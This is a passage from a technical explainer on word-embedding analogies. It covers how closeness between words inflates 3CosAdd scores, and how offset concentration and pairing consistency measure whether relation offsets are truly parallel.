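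Accuracy instead fell on the reversed questions in most relations, by 11 percentage points on average. The largest fall was for US cities, from 69% to 17%. Linzen attributes this to several cities belonging to the same state, which makes their offsets unlikely to be identical. The reversed questions are also less fair, because Illinois:Chicago :: Texas:? has several reasonable answers and only one is counted as correct. But neither point explains the fall for common capitals, from 90% to 53%, since each country in that list has one capital.

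Closeness can explain why accuracy changes when an analogy is reversed, because one word can be another's nearest neighbour without the reverse being true. The nearest word to a capital may be its country, while the nearest words to that country may be other countries. Linzen found that, across 14 relations, the change in 3CosAdd accuracy after reversal had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in accuracy when using b alone. The query word's neighbours therefore predict much of the change, although a correlation over so few relations is imprecise.

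### How accuracy depends on distance

Rogers and colleagues grouped the BATS questions by the cosine between b and b* and computed the accuracy in each group. They did this for 3CosAdd, for 3CosMul and for LRCos, which uses a classifier instead of an offset:

| Cosine of b and b* | Share of questions (GloVe) | 3CosAdd, GloVe | 3CosAdd, word2vec | 3CosMul, GloVe | LRCos, GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
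| 0–0.1 | 8.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 11.0% | 4.1% | 2.7% | 4.3% | 7.4% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 13.1% | 7.1% | 1.7% | 7.6% | 20.8% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 14.0% | 12.1% | 1.9% | 13.6% | 36.7% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 15.9% | 17.3% | 6.3% | 19.6% | 47.9% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 14.0% | 29.7% | 27.2% | 31.9% | 63.5% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 10.1% | 56.2% | 57.8% | 56.9% | 76.4% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 10.3% | 77.3% | 78.1% | 74.8% | 85.6% |
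| 0.8–0.9 | 3.1% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 81.3% | 88.5% |

With GloVe, the query word b and the target b* have a cosine above 0.6 in fewer than a quarter of the questions, but those questions account for about 62% of the correct 3CosAdd answers. When b was among the ten or so nearest words to b*, 3CosAdd got 53% of the questions right with GloVe and 58% with word2vec, compared with 6.5% and 2.2% when b ranked about 90th or lower.

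3CosMul depends almost as much as 3CosAdd on the target being close to the query word. It does slightly better when the cosine between the two words is below 0.7 and slightly worse when it is above that, and it scores 26.7% overall, compared with 26.1% for 3CosAdd. Multiplying the cosines therefore helps with some distant targets, but 3CosMul still misses most of them.

LRCos also favours close targets, because it multiplies a candidate's probability of belonging to the right class by its similarity to b. Still, LRCos is three times as accurate as 3CosAdd when the cosine is between 0.3 and 0.4. In Drozd and colleagues' own tests with skip-gram vectors, it raised accuracy on derivational relations from 11.2% to 45.6%. A low 3CosAdd score therefore doesn't show that the vectors lack information about a relation, since another method may be able to recover it.

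Rogers and colleagues found higher accuracy when the target was in a denser neighbourhood, even though more words near the target should mean more rivals. With GloVe, accuracy was 2% when the target's fifth-nearest neighbour had a cosine of 0.3 to 0.4 with it, and 48% when that cosine was 0.7 to 0.8. They call this counter-intuitive. One possible reason is that a word with many close neighbours is more likely to have b among them.

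The table pools all 40 relations, so it doesn't show that closeness by itself makes a question easy. Grammatical forms of the same word tend to be close together, but they may also have more parallel offsets than other pairs. With GloVe, 3CosAdd scored 59.5% on inflectional relations and 8.2% on derivational ones (the paper's text misprints the second figure as 0.08%). Rogers and colleagues suggest that distance could explain the difference, because *happiness* is used differently from *happy* and should be further away. Less regular offsets could also explain it.

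### Subtracting what closeness already provides

In *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017) corrected for the target's closeness to the query word by giving each question its own baseline. They pooled 152,251 questions in 147 categories from the Google set, the MSR set, BATS and SemEval-2012, a collection of word pairs covering many semantic relations. They used word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia.

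Each question is scored by the target's reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the target comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, so near misses get some credit. The baseline uses the target's rank among the neighbours of b or among the neighbours of a*, whichever is better. It includes a* because of questions like banana:yellow :: sky:?, where *blue* is easy to find because it is close to *yellow*. The baseline can't be used to solve analogies, since it requires knowing the target, but it measures how easy a question is before any arithmetic. The gain is the 3CosAdd score minus the baseline.

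| Category | Baseline | 3CosAdd | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurals (Google) | 0.711 | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| Male–female (Google) | 0.618 | 0.933 | 0.316 |
| Male–female (BATS) | 0.317 | 0.557 | 0.240 |
| Verb to third person (BATS) | 0.239 | 0.843 | 0.604 |
| Common capitals (Google) | 0.200 | 0.950 | 0.750 |

Plurals and capitals both have high 3CosAdd scores, but the baseline already accounts for most of the plurals' score. The mean gain over the baseline was 0.420 for named entities, 0.345 for inflectional relations, 0.106 for derivational relations and zero for other relations of meaning. In that last group, only male–female pairs clearly succeeded. Finley and colleagues point out that the famous king–queen example comes from this category.

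A small gain is hard to interpret when the baseline is high. With a baseline of 0.711, plurals could gain at most 0.289, and Finley and colleagues acknowledge that noun categories may have had too little room to improve. The plural pairs could share a consistent offset that the test doesn't reveal because its questions are too easy to answer without it.

Even a large gain may not come entirely from parallel offsets, because Finley and colleagues take the better of two rankings, one for b and one for a*, without combining the two similarities. A word can rank fairly low on both lists and still be the best match for b and a* together, as *Iraq* might be for *Baghdad* and *Greece*. Linzen's method, which ignores a, finds such words without an offset, and with a ten-word window it accounted for much of the accuracy on common capitals. The gain of 0.750 shows that the arithmetic does far more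 than find a near neighbour, but some of it could come from combining the similarities.

### Is closeness a flaw or part of the relation?

The offset does contribute to the score. In Linzen's study, 3CosAdd beat every baseline in every relation, though by very different margins, and its overall margins over b alone were all at least 33 points. If the example offset were irrelevant to the query pair, adding it should do no better than leaving it out, so closeness can't explain these results by itself. But the raw score exaggerates what offsets achieve, and the baselines show by how much in each relation.

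Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in how people judge analogies. An earlier study had concluded that closeness to the query word was a better predictor than the parallelogram of the range of answers people give. Liu and colleagues gave six language models the same 846 problems and asked people to rate the models' answers and the human ones. People rated the answers of five of the six models higher than human answers, by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Higher ratings were associated with a better fit to a parallelogram in GloVe vectors and with less common words, but not with greater closeness to the query word. This suggests that the parallelogram captures something about good analogies that closeness misses. Because the ratings concern individual answers, they aren't evidence that all the pairs in a relation share a direction.

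A more basic reply is that the two words of a pair should be similar. If *king* and *queen* differ mainly in gender, they should be alike in most other ways. Levy and Goldberg note that a search that considers direction but not distance is likely to answer man:woman :: king:? with feminine words unrelated to royalty. Fournier and colleagues agree that within-pair similarity is relevant for this reason, but warn that it can also produce correct answers where the vectors don't capture the relation.

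A simple calculation shows why word pairs that are close together tend to have more parallel offsets. Suppose all word vectors have length 1, and each offset in a relation is the sum of a shared step of length 0.5 and a difference specific to that pair, which is perpendicular to the shared step and to the other pairs' differences. If these differences also have length 0.5, the two words in each pair have a cosine of 0.75, and any two offsets have a cosine of 0.5. If the differences have length 1, these cosines fall to 0.375 and 0.2. The shared step is equally long in both cases, but it makes up a larger part of the offset when the words are close.

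Fournier and colleagues found that relations with greater within-pair similarity also had higher pairing consistency, which a nearest-neighbour effect alone wouldn't produce. Some of the rise in accuracy in Rogers and colleagues' table could therefore reflect offsets that are more parallel.

Words can be close without having a consistent offset. In Finley and colleagues' results, pairs that name opposite directions had a baseline score of 0.535, one of the highest among the 147 categories. Adding the offset with 3CosAdd made the target rank worse, and the score fell to 0.421.

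## How parallel are the offsets when they are compared directly?

The simplest way to take closeness out of the analogy test is to rank the candidates by direction alone. Levy and Goldberg call this method PairDirection:

answer = the word x, other than a, a* and b, with the highest cos(x − b, a* − a)

For man:woman :: king:?, one method selects the word whose offset from *king* is most nearly parallel to the offset from *man* to *woman*, however far that word is from *king*. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig used this method for the semantic questions in their 2013 paper but didn't mention it there. Levy and Goldberg confirmed its use by writing to them.

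### Searching by direction alone

Levy and Goldberg ran both methods on skip-gram embeddings and on much longer vectors built from word counts, with one entry for each context a word can occur in:

| Vectors | Method | MSR | Google | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 3CosAdd | 53.98% | 62.70% | 38.49% |
| Embedding | PairDirection | 9.26% | 14.51% | 44.77% |
| Word counts | 3CosAdd | 29.04% | 45.05% | 38.54% |
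| Word counts | PairDirection | 0.66% | 0.75% | 45.19% |

On the MSR and Google sets, the answer can be any word in the vocabulary, and PairDirection does badly because it ignores distance. In the invented example, *king* is at (5, −2), *queen* is at (4, 2) and the example offset is (0, 4). Suppose the vocabulary also contains *her* at (1, 20), which is strongly feminine but not royal. PairDirection returns *her*, because the offset from *king* to *her* has a cosine of 0.984 with the example offset, compared with 0.970 for the offset from *king* to *queen*. 3CosAdd still returns *queen*, because *her* has a cosine of only 0.42 with the computed point.

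For each relation, SemEval provides a few typical pairs, such as king:crown and police:badge, and several dozen candidate pairs, such as wife:ring. The method ranks the candidates by how well they fit the relation, so it doesn't have to search for an answer. Levy and Goldberg score each candidate against every typical pair and average the results. The words in each candidate pair are already related, so the ranking depends mostly on direction rather than distance. A random ranking scores 31.2%, according to the Association for Computational Linguistics' results page, *SemEval-2012 Task 2 (State of the art)*. PairDirection scores 45%, which is still modest but nearly doubles the embedding's margin over chance, from about 7 points to about 14.

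The word-count vectors show most clearly that a failed search doesn't mean the offsets are unrelated. With PairDirection, they found the target in fewer than 1% of the open questions but ranked the SemEval pairs slightly better than the embedding did. An open question counts as correct only if the target ranks first, and Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words. Even if the target's offset were more parallel to the example than the offsets of 99.99% of those words, about 19 words would still rank above it.

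### Ten example pairs for one target

How much the offsets of a single relation can differ is easiest to see when everything else in the question stays fixed. Rogers and colleagues took *marry* as the query word and *remarry* as the target, and ran 3CosAdd with ten example pairs that all add the prefix *re-*:

| Example pair | Answer | Score of the answer | Score of *remarry* |
|---|---|---|---|
| acquire:reacquire | fiancée | 0.54 | below 0.51 |
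| tell:retell | betrothed | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| engage:reengage | eloped | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| appear:reappear | marries | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| establish:reestablish | marries | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| invest:reinvest | marries | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| adjust:readjust | marrying | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| arrange:rearrange | marrying | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| discover:rediscover | marrying | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| apply:reapply | remarry | 0.53 | 0.53 |

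Only apply:reapply gives the right answer. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* is the same in every row, so Rogers and colleagues correctly conclude that the example offsets must differ. The table doesn't show by how much, because its scores are cosines with the computed point, which also depend on how close *remarry* is to *marry*. *Remarry* scored higher with *appear*, *invest* and *adjust* than with *apply*, but other forms of *marry* scored higher still in those rows, so success doesn't mean that apply:reapply had the best offset of the ten. Fournier and colleagues also object that this is a single example, and that a baseline would have to come from unrelated pairs.

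Irregular offsets can be expected even for a relation as simple as the prefix *re-*. Rogers and colleagues suggest that verbs with *re-* should turn up near words like *again*, but there is no reason for this to happen equally for every verb. *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues, 2015) gives a more extreme example, *union* and *reunion*. Text that mentions a *union* is often about trade unions, while a *reunion* is a social gathering, so the offset between them includes a change of subject as well as the meaning of the prefix.

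### The average cosine within a relation

To find out how parallel the offsets of a relation are overall, we can compare every offset with every other. Fournier and colleagues scale each offset to length 1, which gives o_1, o_2 and so on up to o_N for a relation of N pairs, and take the mean of all the cosines:

offset concentration = (1 / (N(N − 1))) × the sum of o_i · o_j over all i ≠ j

A BATS relation of 50 pairs has 1,225 such comparisons. The concentration is 1 if all the offsets point the same way and about 0 if they have nothing in common. No vocabulary search is involved, so neither the exclusion rule nor the presence of rival words can affect the result. Fournier and colleagues computed it for six embeddings, averaged over the ten relations of each type:

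| Embedding | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | .295 | .156 | .198 | .031 |
| GloVe | .345 | .237 | .255 | .004 |
| dict2vec | .099 | .079 | .213 | .024 |
| Numberbatch | .357 | .224 | .251 | .034 |
| BERT tokens | .217 | .178 | .151 | .016 |
| GPT-2 tokens | .097 | .270 | .071 | .011 |

In word2vec, these means correspond to angles of about 73, 81, 79 and 88 degrees. The offsets are far from parallel in all of the embeddings, unlike the arrows in the textbook picture.

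The values also explain little of the ranking on the standard analogy test, and in three cases accuracy is a misleading guide to how parallel the offsets are. On inflectional relations, dict2vec and GPT-2 have almost the same concentration, .099 and .097, but their accuracies are 50.3% and 11.9%. Numberbatch has the most parallel inflectional offsets of the six but ranks fifth in accuracy. On lexicographic relations, GloVe has the highest accuracy, 8.0%, though its offsets are on average almost exactly perpendicular.

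### Is a cosine of 0.3 large or small?

Two offsets 73 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.3, are much more closely aligned than random directions in 300 dimensions usually are. The cosines between random directions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.058. A cosine of 0.3 is more than five standard deviations above that mean and would occur by chance about once in ten million comparisons.

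The simple model from the previous section treats each offset as a shared step plus a difference specific to its pair. Under this model, the cosine between two equally long offsets is the fraction of their squared length that comes from the shared step. A concentration of .295 then means that about 30% of the squared length is common to the relation and 70% is specific to the pair. Each offset would have a cosine of √.295, or 0.54, with the common direction, noticeably higher than its cosine with any other offset. For the lexicographic relations, the common share is 3%.

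The figure of one in ten million assumes that the directions are spread evenly through the space, but real word vectors are not. Fournier and colleagues measured a baseline with random pairs, using words drawn from the vocabulary without regard to any relation, and found a mean offset concentration of .000. The mean would be zero in any embedding, so this result does not confirm, as they take it to, that concentration is unlikely to arise by chance in these vectors. Either word in a random pair could equally well have come first, and swapping them reverses the offset, so every positive cosine is as likely as the negative cosine of the same size. The two cancel out in the mean even if the vectors are crowded into a small part of the space.

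What crowding changes is the spread. Suppose the cosines between random offsets followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.058. Their mean would still be zero, but about 2% of them would be above 0.3, so a single pair of offsets with that cosine would no longer be remarkable. The average over a whole relation is much steadier. With 50 random pairs, its standard deviation is that of a single cosine divided by √1,225, which is 35. Even in the crowded case this is about 0.004, so a concentration of .156 or .295 can't be an accident of the draw. (Whether it reflects the relation is a separate matter, which needs a comparison with shuffled pairs.)

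The same symmetry helps to explain the low lexicographic values. *Sofa* and *couch* are synonyms in either order, so their offsets should cancel out much as those of random pairs do, unless the list orders synonyms by some rule, such as putting the more common word first. Vylomova and colleagues left synonyms out of their study because the relation has no fixed direction. They add that similarity has no consistent content for an offset to capture, except that the offset should be short. Antonyms may be too broad a group, with more regular offsets within narrower classes. A 2013 study by Makrai, Nemeskey and Kornai, as summarised by Vylomova and colleagues, divided antonyms into classes such as quality, time and distance. In about two thirds of the classes, the offsets were significantly more correlated than random ones.

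The spread of cosines within a relation also matters, because very different arrangements of offsets can have the same mean cosine. For example, 50 pairs could fall into two groups of 25, with an offset cosine of 0.6 within each group and 0 between the groups. Their concentration would be .294, practically the same as word2vec's inflectional average. Yet the two groups would have perpendicular directions, and the average direction would describe neither group well. Fournier and colleagues' histogram of the individual word2vec cosines shows that most are small and positive, which fits a weak common direction better than two perpendicular groups. But the histogram pools ten relations at a time, so it can't rule out such groups within a single relation.

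### Comparing offsets with their own average

A common shortcut is to average all the offsets of a relation, treat the average as the relation's direction, and report how similar the offsets are to it. This makes any set of offsets look more consistent than it is, because each offset is part of the average it is compared with.

The effect is clearest with 50 offsets of length 1 that are all perpendicular to one another. Each has a dot product of 1/50 with their average, which comes entirely from its own contribution to that average. The average has a length of √(1/50), so each offset's cosine with it is (1/50) / √(1/50) = √(1/50), or about 0.14. All 50 offsets therefore have a positive cosine with the average, even though the cosine between any two of them is 0.

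Fournier and colleagues derive the general formula in an appendix. The mean cosine between the offsets and their average equals the length of that average (before scaling it to length 1). Squaring the sum of N offsets gives N terms of the form o_i · o_i, each equal to 1, and N(N − 1) terms that make up the offset concentration, here OCS. Dividing by N² and taking the root gives

mean cosine with the average = √(1/N + OCS × (N − 1)/N)

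The 1/N term is each offset's contribution to its own score, and it is larger for short lists. Ten unrelated offsets would have a mean cosine of 0.32 with their average, and five would have 0.45.

Comparing each offset with the average of the others fixes this, because the expected cosine for unrelated offsets is then zero. The table shows both calculations for a relation of 50 pairs with word2vec's average concentration for relations of its type. The values in the last column are approximate.

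| Type of relation | Offset concentration | Cosine with the average of all 50 | Cosine with the average of the other 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | .295 | .56 | .53 |
| Encyclopedic | .198 | .46 | .43 |
| Derivational | .156 | .42 | .37 |
| Lexicographic | .031 | .22 | .14 |
| Unrelated offsets | 0 | .14 | 0 |

With 50 pairs, the error hardly matters for inflectional relations, but it accounts for more than a third of the lexicographic value. A mean cosine of .56 and a concentration of .295 describe the same offsets, so the higher figure isn't evidence of stronger alignment. Papers that report different measures can't be compared without converting the figures.

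### Sorting offsets without the labels

Offset concentration is measured within one relation at a time, so it can't show whether two relations have different directions. Vylomova and colleagues tested this by computing the offsets of 12,458 word pairs from 15 relations and clustering all the offsets together by similarity, without using the relation labels. If each relation had its own direction, the clusters should match the relations.

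Vylomova and colleagues used the V-measure to score how well the clusters matched the relations. It is 1 when every cluster contains one relation and every relation falls in one cluster. The word2vec vectors trained on Google News scored about 0.36, GloVe about 0.31, and two older embeddings about 0.21. They consider this encouraging because the best systems on a related task, sorting the uses of a word by meaning, had scored under 0.2, but all four scores are still far from 1.

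The average combines relations that clustered very differently. For each relation, Vylomova and colleagues computed how widely its pairs were scattered over the clusters, on a scale where 0 means that all of them fell into one cluster. In word2vec, the grammatical relations scored between 0.05 and 0.09, and a single cluster held around 90% of the pairs that link a verb to its third-person form (*accept*, *accepts*). Relations of meaning, such as part and whole or cause and effect, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The tight clustering of the verb pairs also depends on the embedding. In the two older embeddings, which were trained on 37 million words instead of 100 billion, the third-person pairs scored 0.44 and 0.49, about as scattered as the relations of meaning were in word2vec.

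Some of the mistakes show what the offsets contain besides the relation. Pairs like *study*:*studies* and *run*:*runs*, where both words can also be nouns, were grouped with pairs that link a verb to a noun. The part–whole pairs split by topic into separate clusters for weapons, dwellings and vehicles, like the two perpendicular groups described above. Collective-noun pairs such as *army*:*ants* fell into a large mixed cluster of pairs whose second word was an animal, where the animal rather than the relation determined the direction of the offset.

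A trained classifier does much better than clustering. When Vylomova and colleagues gave a classifier the offsets from nine of the relations, it identified the relation with an average F-score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. This shows that the offsets contain enough information to tell the nine relations apart, but not that they are parallel within each relation. The classifier only needs a relation's offsets to fall on the right side of a boundary, and offsets on the same side can still point in different directions.

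The boundaries also included too many wrong pairs. When Vylomova and colleagues added random word pairs to the test, separate classifiers for each relation accepted *have*:*works* as a third-person form and *turn*:*took* as a past tense. Only 13% of the pairs that the part–whole classifier accepted were correct. After they retrained it with reversed and shuffled pairs as counterexamples, 95% of the pairs it accepted were correct, but the share of true pairs it found fell from 96% to 84%.

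### Do people see the same similarities?

Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared offset cosines with human judgements to test whether people see more similar relations in word pairs whose offsets are more parallel. They took 30 word pairs from each of ten SemEval relations, compared every pair with the 29 others in its relation, and added 1,850 comparisons between different relations. At least ten people rated each comparison from 1 (extremely different) to 7 (extremely similar). The mean rating was 5.01 within a relation and 2.70 between relations of different general types, so the raters recognised the categories.

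The offset cosines predicted these ratings much better for some relations than for others. They did best on pairs of a person and a tool, such as soldier:gun and farmer:tractor. They failed completely on synonyms, on opposites, and on pairs where the second word names something the first is not (fire:cold). A measure that also takes the offsets' lengths into account did better on the last two and very well on pairs like library:book, though it was no better overall. In the later journal article *Parallelograms revisited*, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths checked whether the variation arose because people disagreed more about some relations than others, and found that this didn't appear to be the reason.

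Chen and colleagues also plotted the offsets in two dimensions, where the person–tool arrows look almost perfectly parallel. Such plots are popular, but they keep only the two directions in which the words vary most and discard the other 298. Chen and colleagues warn that this loses too much information to settle the question, which is why they collected the ratings.

Across a broad mix of relations, the cosine between two word pairs' offsets correlates weakly with people's ratings of how similar the pairs' relations are. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 in GloVe, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ratings. They then trained a transformation of the whole space to make analogies fit the parallelogram better, but the correlation rose only to 0.22.

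Cosines between offsets can't perfectly match people's ratings of relational similarity, because cosines have mathematical properties that the ratings lack. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order. But when Chen and colleagues showed people angry:smile first and exhausted:run second, the mean rating was 4.76, and in the opposite order it was 2.36. Of the 500 comparisons they tested both ways, 77 differed significantly, where chance would produce about 25. People also rate nurse:patient as similar to mother:baby, and mother:baby as similar to frog:tadpole, but not nurse:patient as similar to frog:tadpole. The first two pairs share the relation of caring for someone, while mother:baby and frog:tadpole share the relation of parent to offspring. An offset gives each pair a single direction, so it can't represent a different relation in each comparison.

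## Can offsets line up without encoding the relation?

Offsets can be parallel simply because a relation's first words are in one part of the space and its second words in another, as with countries and capitals. The gap between the two clusters then aligns the offsets, even if countries are paired with the wrong capitals.

### How two clusters produce parallel offsets

In this invented example, mismatched pairs have more parallel offsets than true pairs. One country is at (0, 1) and its capital is at (10, −1), while another country is at (0, −1) and its capital is at (10, 1). The true offsets are (10, −2) and (10, 2), and their cosine is (100 − 4)/104, or .92. If we match each country with the other's capital, both offsets become (10, 0) and their cosine is 1.0. The .92 comes entirely from the gap of 10 between the country and capital clusters, which are each only 2 wide, so it is not strong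 evidence of a capital-city direction.

The same thing happens with less extreme clusters. Write m for the step from the average country to the average capital. It plays the part of the shared step in the earlier model, and the positions of the words within their clusters supply the differences between pairs. With many pairs and offsets of about equal length, the mean cosine between offsets is therefore roughly

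|m|² / (average squared length of an offset)

Suppose the cluster centres are 1 apart, and each word lies at a distance of 1 from its centre in a direction unrelated to any other word's. The squared length of an offset then averages 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the mean cosine between offsets is about .33. That is higher than word2vec's average for any of the four types of BATS relation, even though nothing in these clusters connects a country with its capital.

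### What an average offset leaves out

Averaging the offsets of many pairs doesn't help, because the average is the same for any matching:

mean of (a* − a) = (mean of the second words) − (mean of the first words)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on which words are paired together. In the example, the true pairs and the wrong pairs both have the mean offset (10, 0). We therefore can't use an averaged difference to tell whether the pairing matters, however many pairs we average. This is exactly true only for unscaled offsets. If we scale each offset to length 1 before averaging, as Fournier and colleagues do, the mean can change with the pairing. In the example, it still points along (1, 0), but its length is .98 for the true pairs and 1 for the wrong ones.

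Some methods for studying bias in embeddings depend on how words are paired, and others don't. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) examines how researchers derive a direction such as gender from two lists of "seed" words. It describes the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) as taking the difference between the mean vectors of the two lists, which doesn't require pairing the words. The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues does need matched pairs, such as *she* with *he* and *mother* with *father*. It subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its words, then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the resulting vectors vary most. Shuffling one list can change the PCA direction but has no effect on the difference of means.

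van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated Antoniak and Mimno's test of this with skip-gram vectors trained on *New York Times* articles. They ranked the whole vocabulary along the main PCA direction. With correctly matched gender pairs, male words were at one end and female words at the other. With the same words shuffled, gendered words were still at the extremes, but the two genders were mixed. With random pairs, neither end had gendered words. When they took the words from both ends of the correct direction and ranked them along the shuffled one, *she* and *his* were both at the top.

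Van der Togt and colleagues found that the main direction usually accounted for a much larger share of the variation with true pairs than with shuffled ones. A likely reason is that a mismatched pair such as *he* and *mother* differs in more than gender, since one is a pronoun and the other a noun, and correct matching cancels many of these other differences. For some seed lists, however, the shuffled pairs did better.

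### Why plots look convincing

Two-dimensional plots can hide the pairing too. Schluter points out that if we apply PCA to the whole vocabulary, a relation would be visible only by luck, because the line between paired words may be almost perpendicular to the plane of the plot. Applying PCA only to the words of one relation creates the opposite problem: as long as the two groups form clusters, the plot will show one group on each side, and the lines between them will look parallel.

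This effect can be strong. Suppose the clusters from above, with centres 1 apart and each word 1 from its own centre, contain 50 countries and 50 capitals in 300 dimensions. Suppose also that a country's position in its cluster is unrelated to its capital's position in the other. The gap between the clusters is the largest source of variation, so PCA puts it on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis shows only one of the many other directions in which the words differ. By a rough calculation, the arrows in the plot have a mean pairwise cosine of about .95, compared with .33 in the full space. Drawing the same plot with shuffled pairs would show whether the pairing contributes anything to its appearance.

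### Comparing true pairs with shuffled ones

Fournier and colleagues measure pairing consistency by asking whether true offsets are more parallel than shuffled ones. For a relation of 50 pairs, the procedure is:

1. Compute the offsets of the true pairs and the cosine between every two of them, which gives 1,225 cosines.
2. Keep the first words in place and shuffle the second words, avoiding the true pairs. Compute the 1,225 cosines between the new offsets.
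3. Compare the two sets of cosines by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a cosine picked at random from the true set is higher than one picked from the shuffled set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 50 different shuffles and average the results.

A score of 1 means every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one, and .5 means shuffling makes no difference. A score below .5 means the true offsets are less parallel than the shuffled ones. The two-country example scores 0 because its only true cosine is .92 and its only shuffled cosine is 1.0.

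The score measures how often the true cosines are higher than the shuffled ones, not by how much. If all the true cosines were .02 and all the shuffled ones .01, the score would be 1, although the offsets would be almost perpendicular. Interpreting pairing consistency therefore also requires offset concentration, the mean cosine between a relation's offsets. The 1,225 cosines come from only 50 offsets, so they aren't independent, and a score slightly above .5 is weaker evidence than it would be if they were.

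To see how much concentration arises without any relation, Fournier and colleagues also built artificial sets of pairs from the BATS words:

- shuffled pairs within each relation;
- mismatched categories, which take the second words from another relation, so that singular nouns might be paired with past-tense verbs;
- random first or second words, which replace one of the two lists with words from the whole vocabulary.

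The table gives the offset concentration of each set in word2vec. The last row gives the pairing consistency of the true pairs.

| Pairs | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | .295 | .156 | .198 | .031 |
| Shuffled | .111 | .088 | .170 | .015 |
| Mismatched categories, same type | .147 | .120 | .260 | .093 |
| Mismatched categories, different types | .175 | .173 | .223 | .134 |
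| Random first words | .090 | .075 | .204 | .069 |
| Random second words | .063 | .060 | .137 | .059 |
| **Pairing consistency of true pairs** | **.851** | **.679** | **.559** | **.539** |

All the artificial sets have a pairing consistency between .499 and .501, as they should, since their words have no correct matching to lose.

The concentration of offsets depends on correct matching much more for inflectional relations than for encyclopedic ones. Shuffling the pairs reduces it from .295 to .111 for inflectional relations, a drop of more than 60%. For encyclopedic relations, it falls only from .198 to .170, so about 86% remains. Mismatched encyclopedic categories reach .260, well above the true pairs. Even random words paired with the second words of encyclopedic relations reach .204, so one compact cluster is enough to align the offsets.

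Only the inflectional relations have a higher concentration than every artificial set. Fournier and colleagues suggest that mismatched categories can have a higher concentration than true ones because the mismatched categories are further apart. This fits the formula for two clusters, in which a larger |m| raises the mean cosine however the words are paired.

### What shuffling changes

Since the mean offset m stays the same under any matching, a wrong matching can make the offsets vary more only by making them longer on average. Writing o for an offset, the exact relation is

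average of |o − m|² = average of |o|² − |m|²

The left-hand side measures how widely the offsets scatter around their mean, and |o| is the distance between the two words of a pair. The matching with the least scatter is therefore the one with the smallest average squared distance between paired words. In the two-country example, that average is 104 for the true pairs and 100 for the wrong ones, so the wrong pairs look more regular.

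If the offsets within each word2vec set are about equally long, we can estimate from this that shuffling makes the average squared distance between inflectional partners about 2.7 times as large, since their concentration falls from .295 to .111. For encyclopedic partners, it becomes only about 1.2 times as large.

Pairing consistency therefore depends partly on within-pair similarity, the closeness that inflates scores on the standard test. A high score requires true partners to be closer than wrong ones, but it also requires a common step between the two classes. Without one, as with synonyms, the average dot product between offsets stays near zero, however short the offsets are.

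The low encyclopedic score may partly come from the word lists. In relations such as thing:colour, several things have the same colour. If a shuffle swaps the colours of *snow* and *sugar*, both are still paired with *white*, and the offsets don't change. These repeated answers make shuffled offsets look more like true ones. Without a score for each relation, the average of .559 doesn't show how well word2vec represents countries and capitals.

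Shuffled pairs are an easy contrast because pairing *Canada* with *Beijing* removes almost every connection between the words. Pairing it with *Toronto* would keep most of those connections and remove only the capital relation. A score above .5 shows that the offsets carry information about which words belong together, but not that they distinguish "capital of" from a looser relation such as "well-known city in".

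### How the ranking of embeddings changes

Fournier and colleagues computed the same scores for other embeddings:

| Embedding | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | .851 | .679 | .559 | .539 |
| GloVe | .860 | .710 | .623 | .550 |
| dict2vec | .700 | .630 | .628 | .534 |
| Numberbatch | .924 | .805 | .674 | .552 |

Numberbatch has the highest pairing consistency for all four types of relation, even when compared with the fixed token vectors of BERT and GPT-2, though its lead on lexicographic relations is only .002, which is too small to mean much. On the standard analogy test, it ranked fifth of six on inflectional relations and last on derivational ones, so anyone who chose an embedding by its analogy score would have rejected the one with the most consistent pairs. Fournier and colleagues note that the ranking by pairing consistency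 agrees better with the evaluations that Numberbatch's developers had published.

The ranking of relation types also depends on the measure. In GloVe, encyclopedic relations have higher standard accuracy and slightly higher offset concentration than derivational ones, but lower pairing consistency (.623 against .710). Fournier and colleagues conclude that the high encyclopedic accuracy of some embeddings is probably an artefact of how their words cluster. The offset from an example pair moves the query word towards the right class, and the right member of that class can then be found by its closeness.

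### Does learning from context favour matched positions?

Schluter argues that there is no reason to expect pairing consistency in embeddings learned from plain text. Learning from context puts *Frenchman*, *Spaniard* and *Dane* close together, and likewise *French*, *Spanish* and *Danish*. But in her view, nothing makes the position of *Dane* among the nationalities match the position of *Danish* among the languages.

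Schluter supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose we shuffle the vectors of the nationalities among themselves and leave the languages where they are. The average similarity between nationalities stays the same, because the group still contains the same vectors, but the analogies no longer work. She concludes that analogies arise in these embeddings more or less by chance, unless someone builds them into the learning method.

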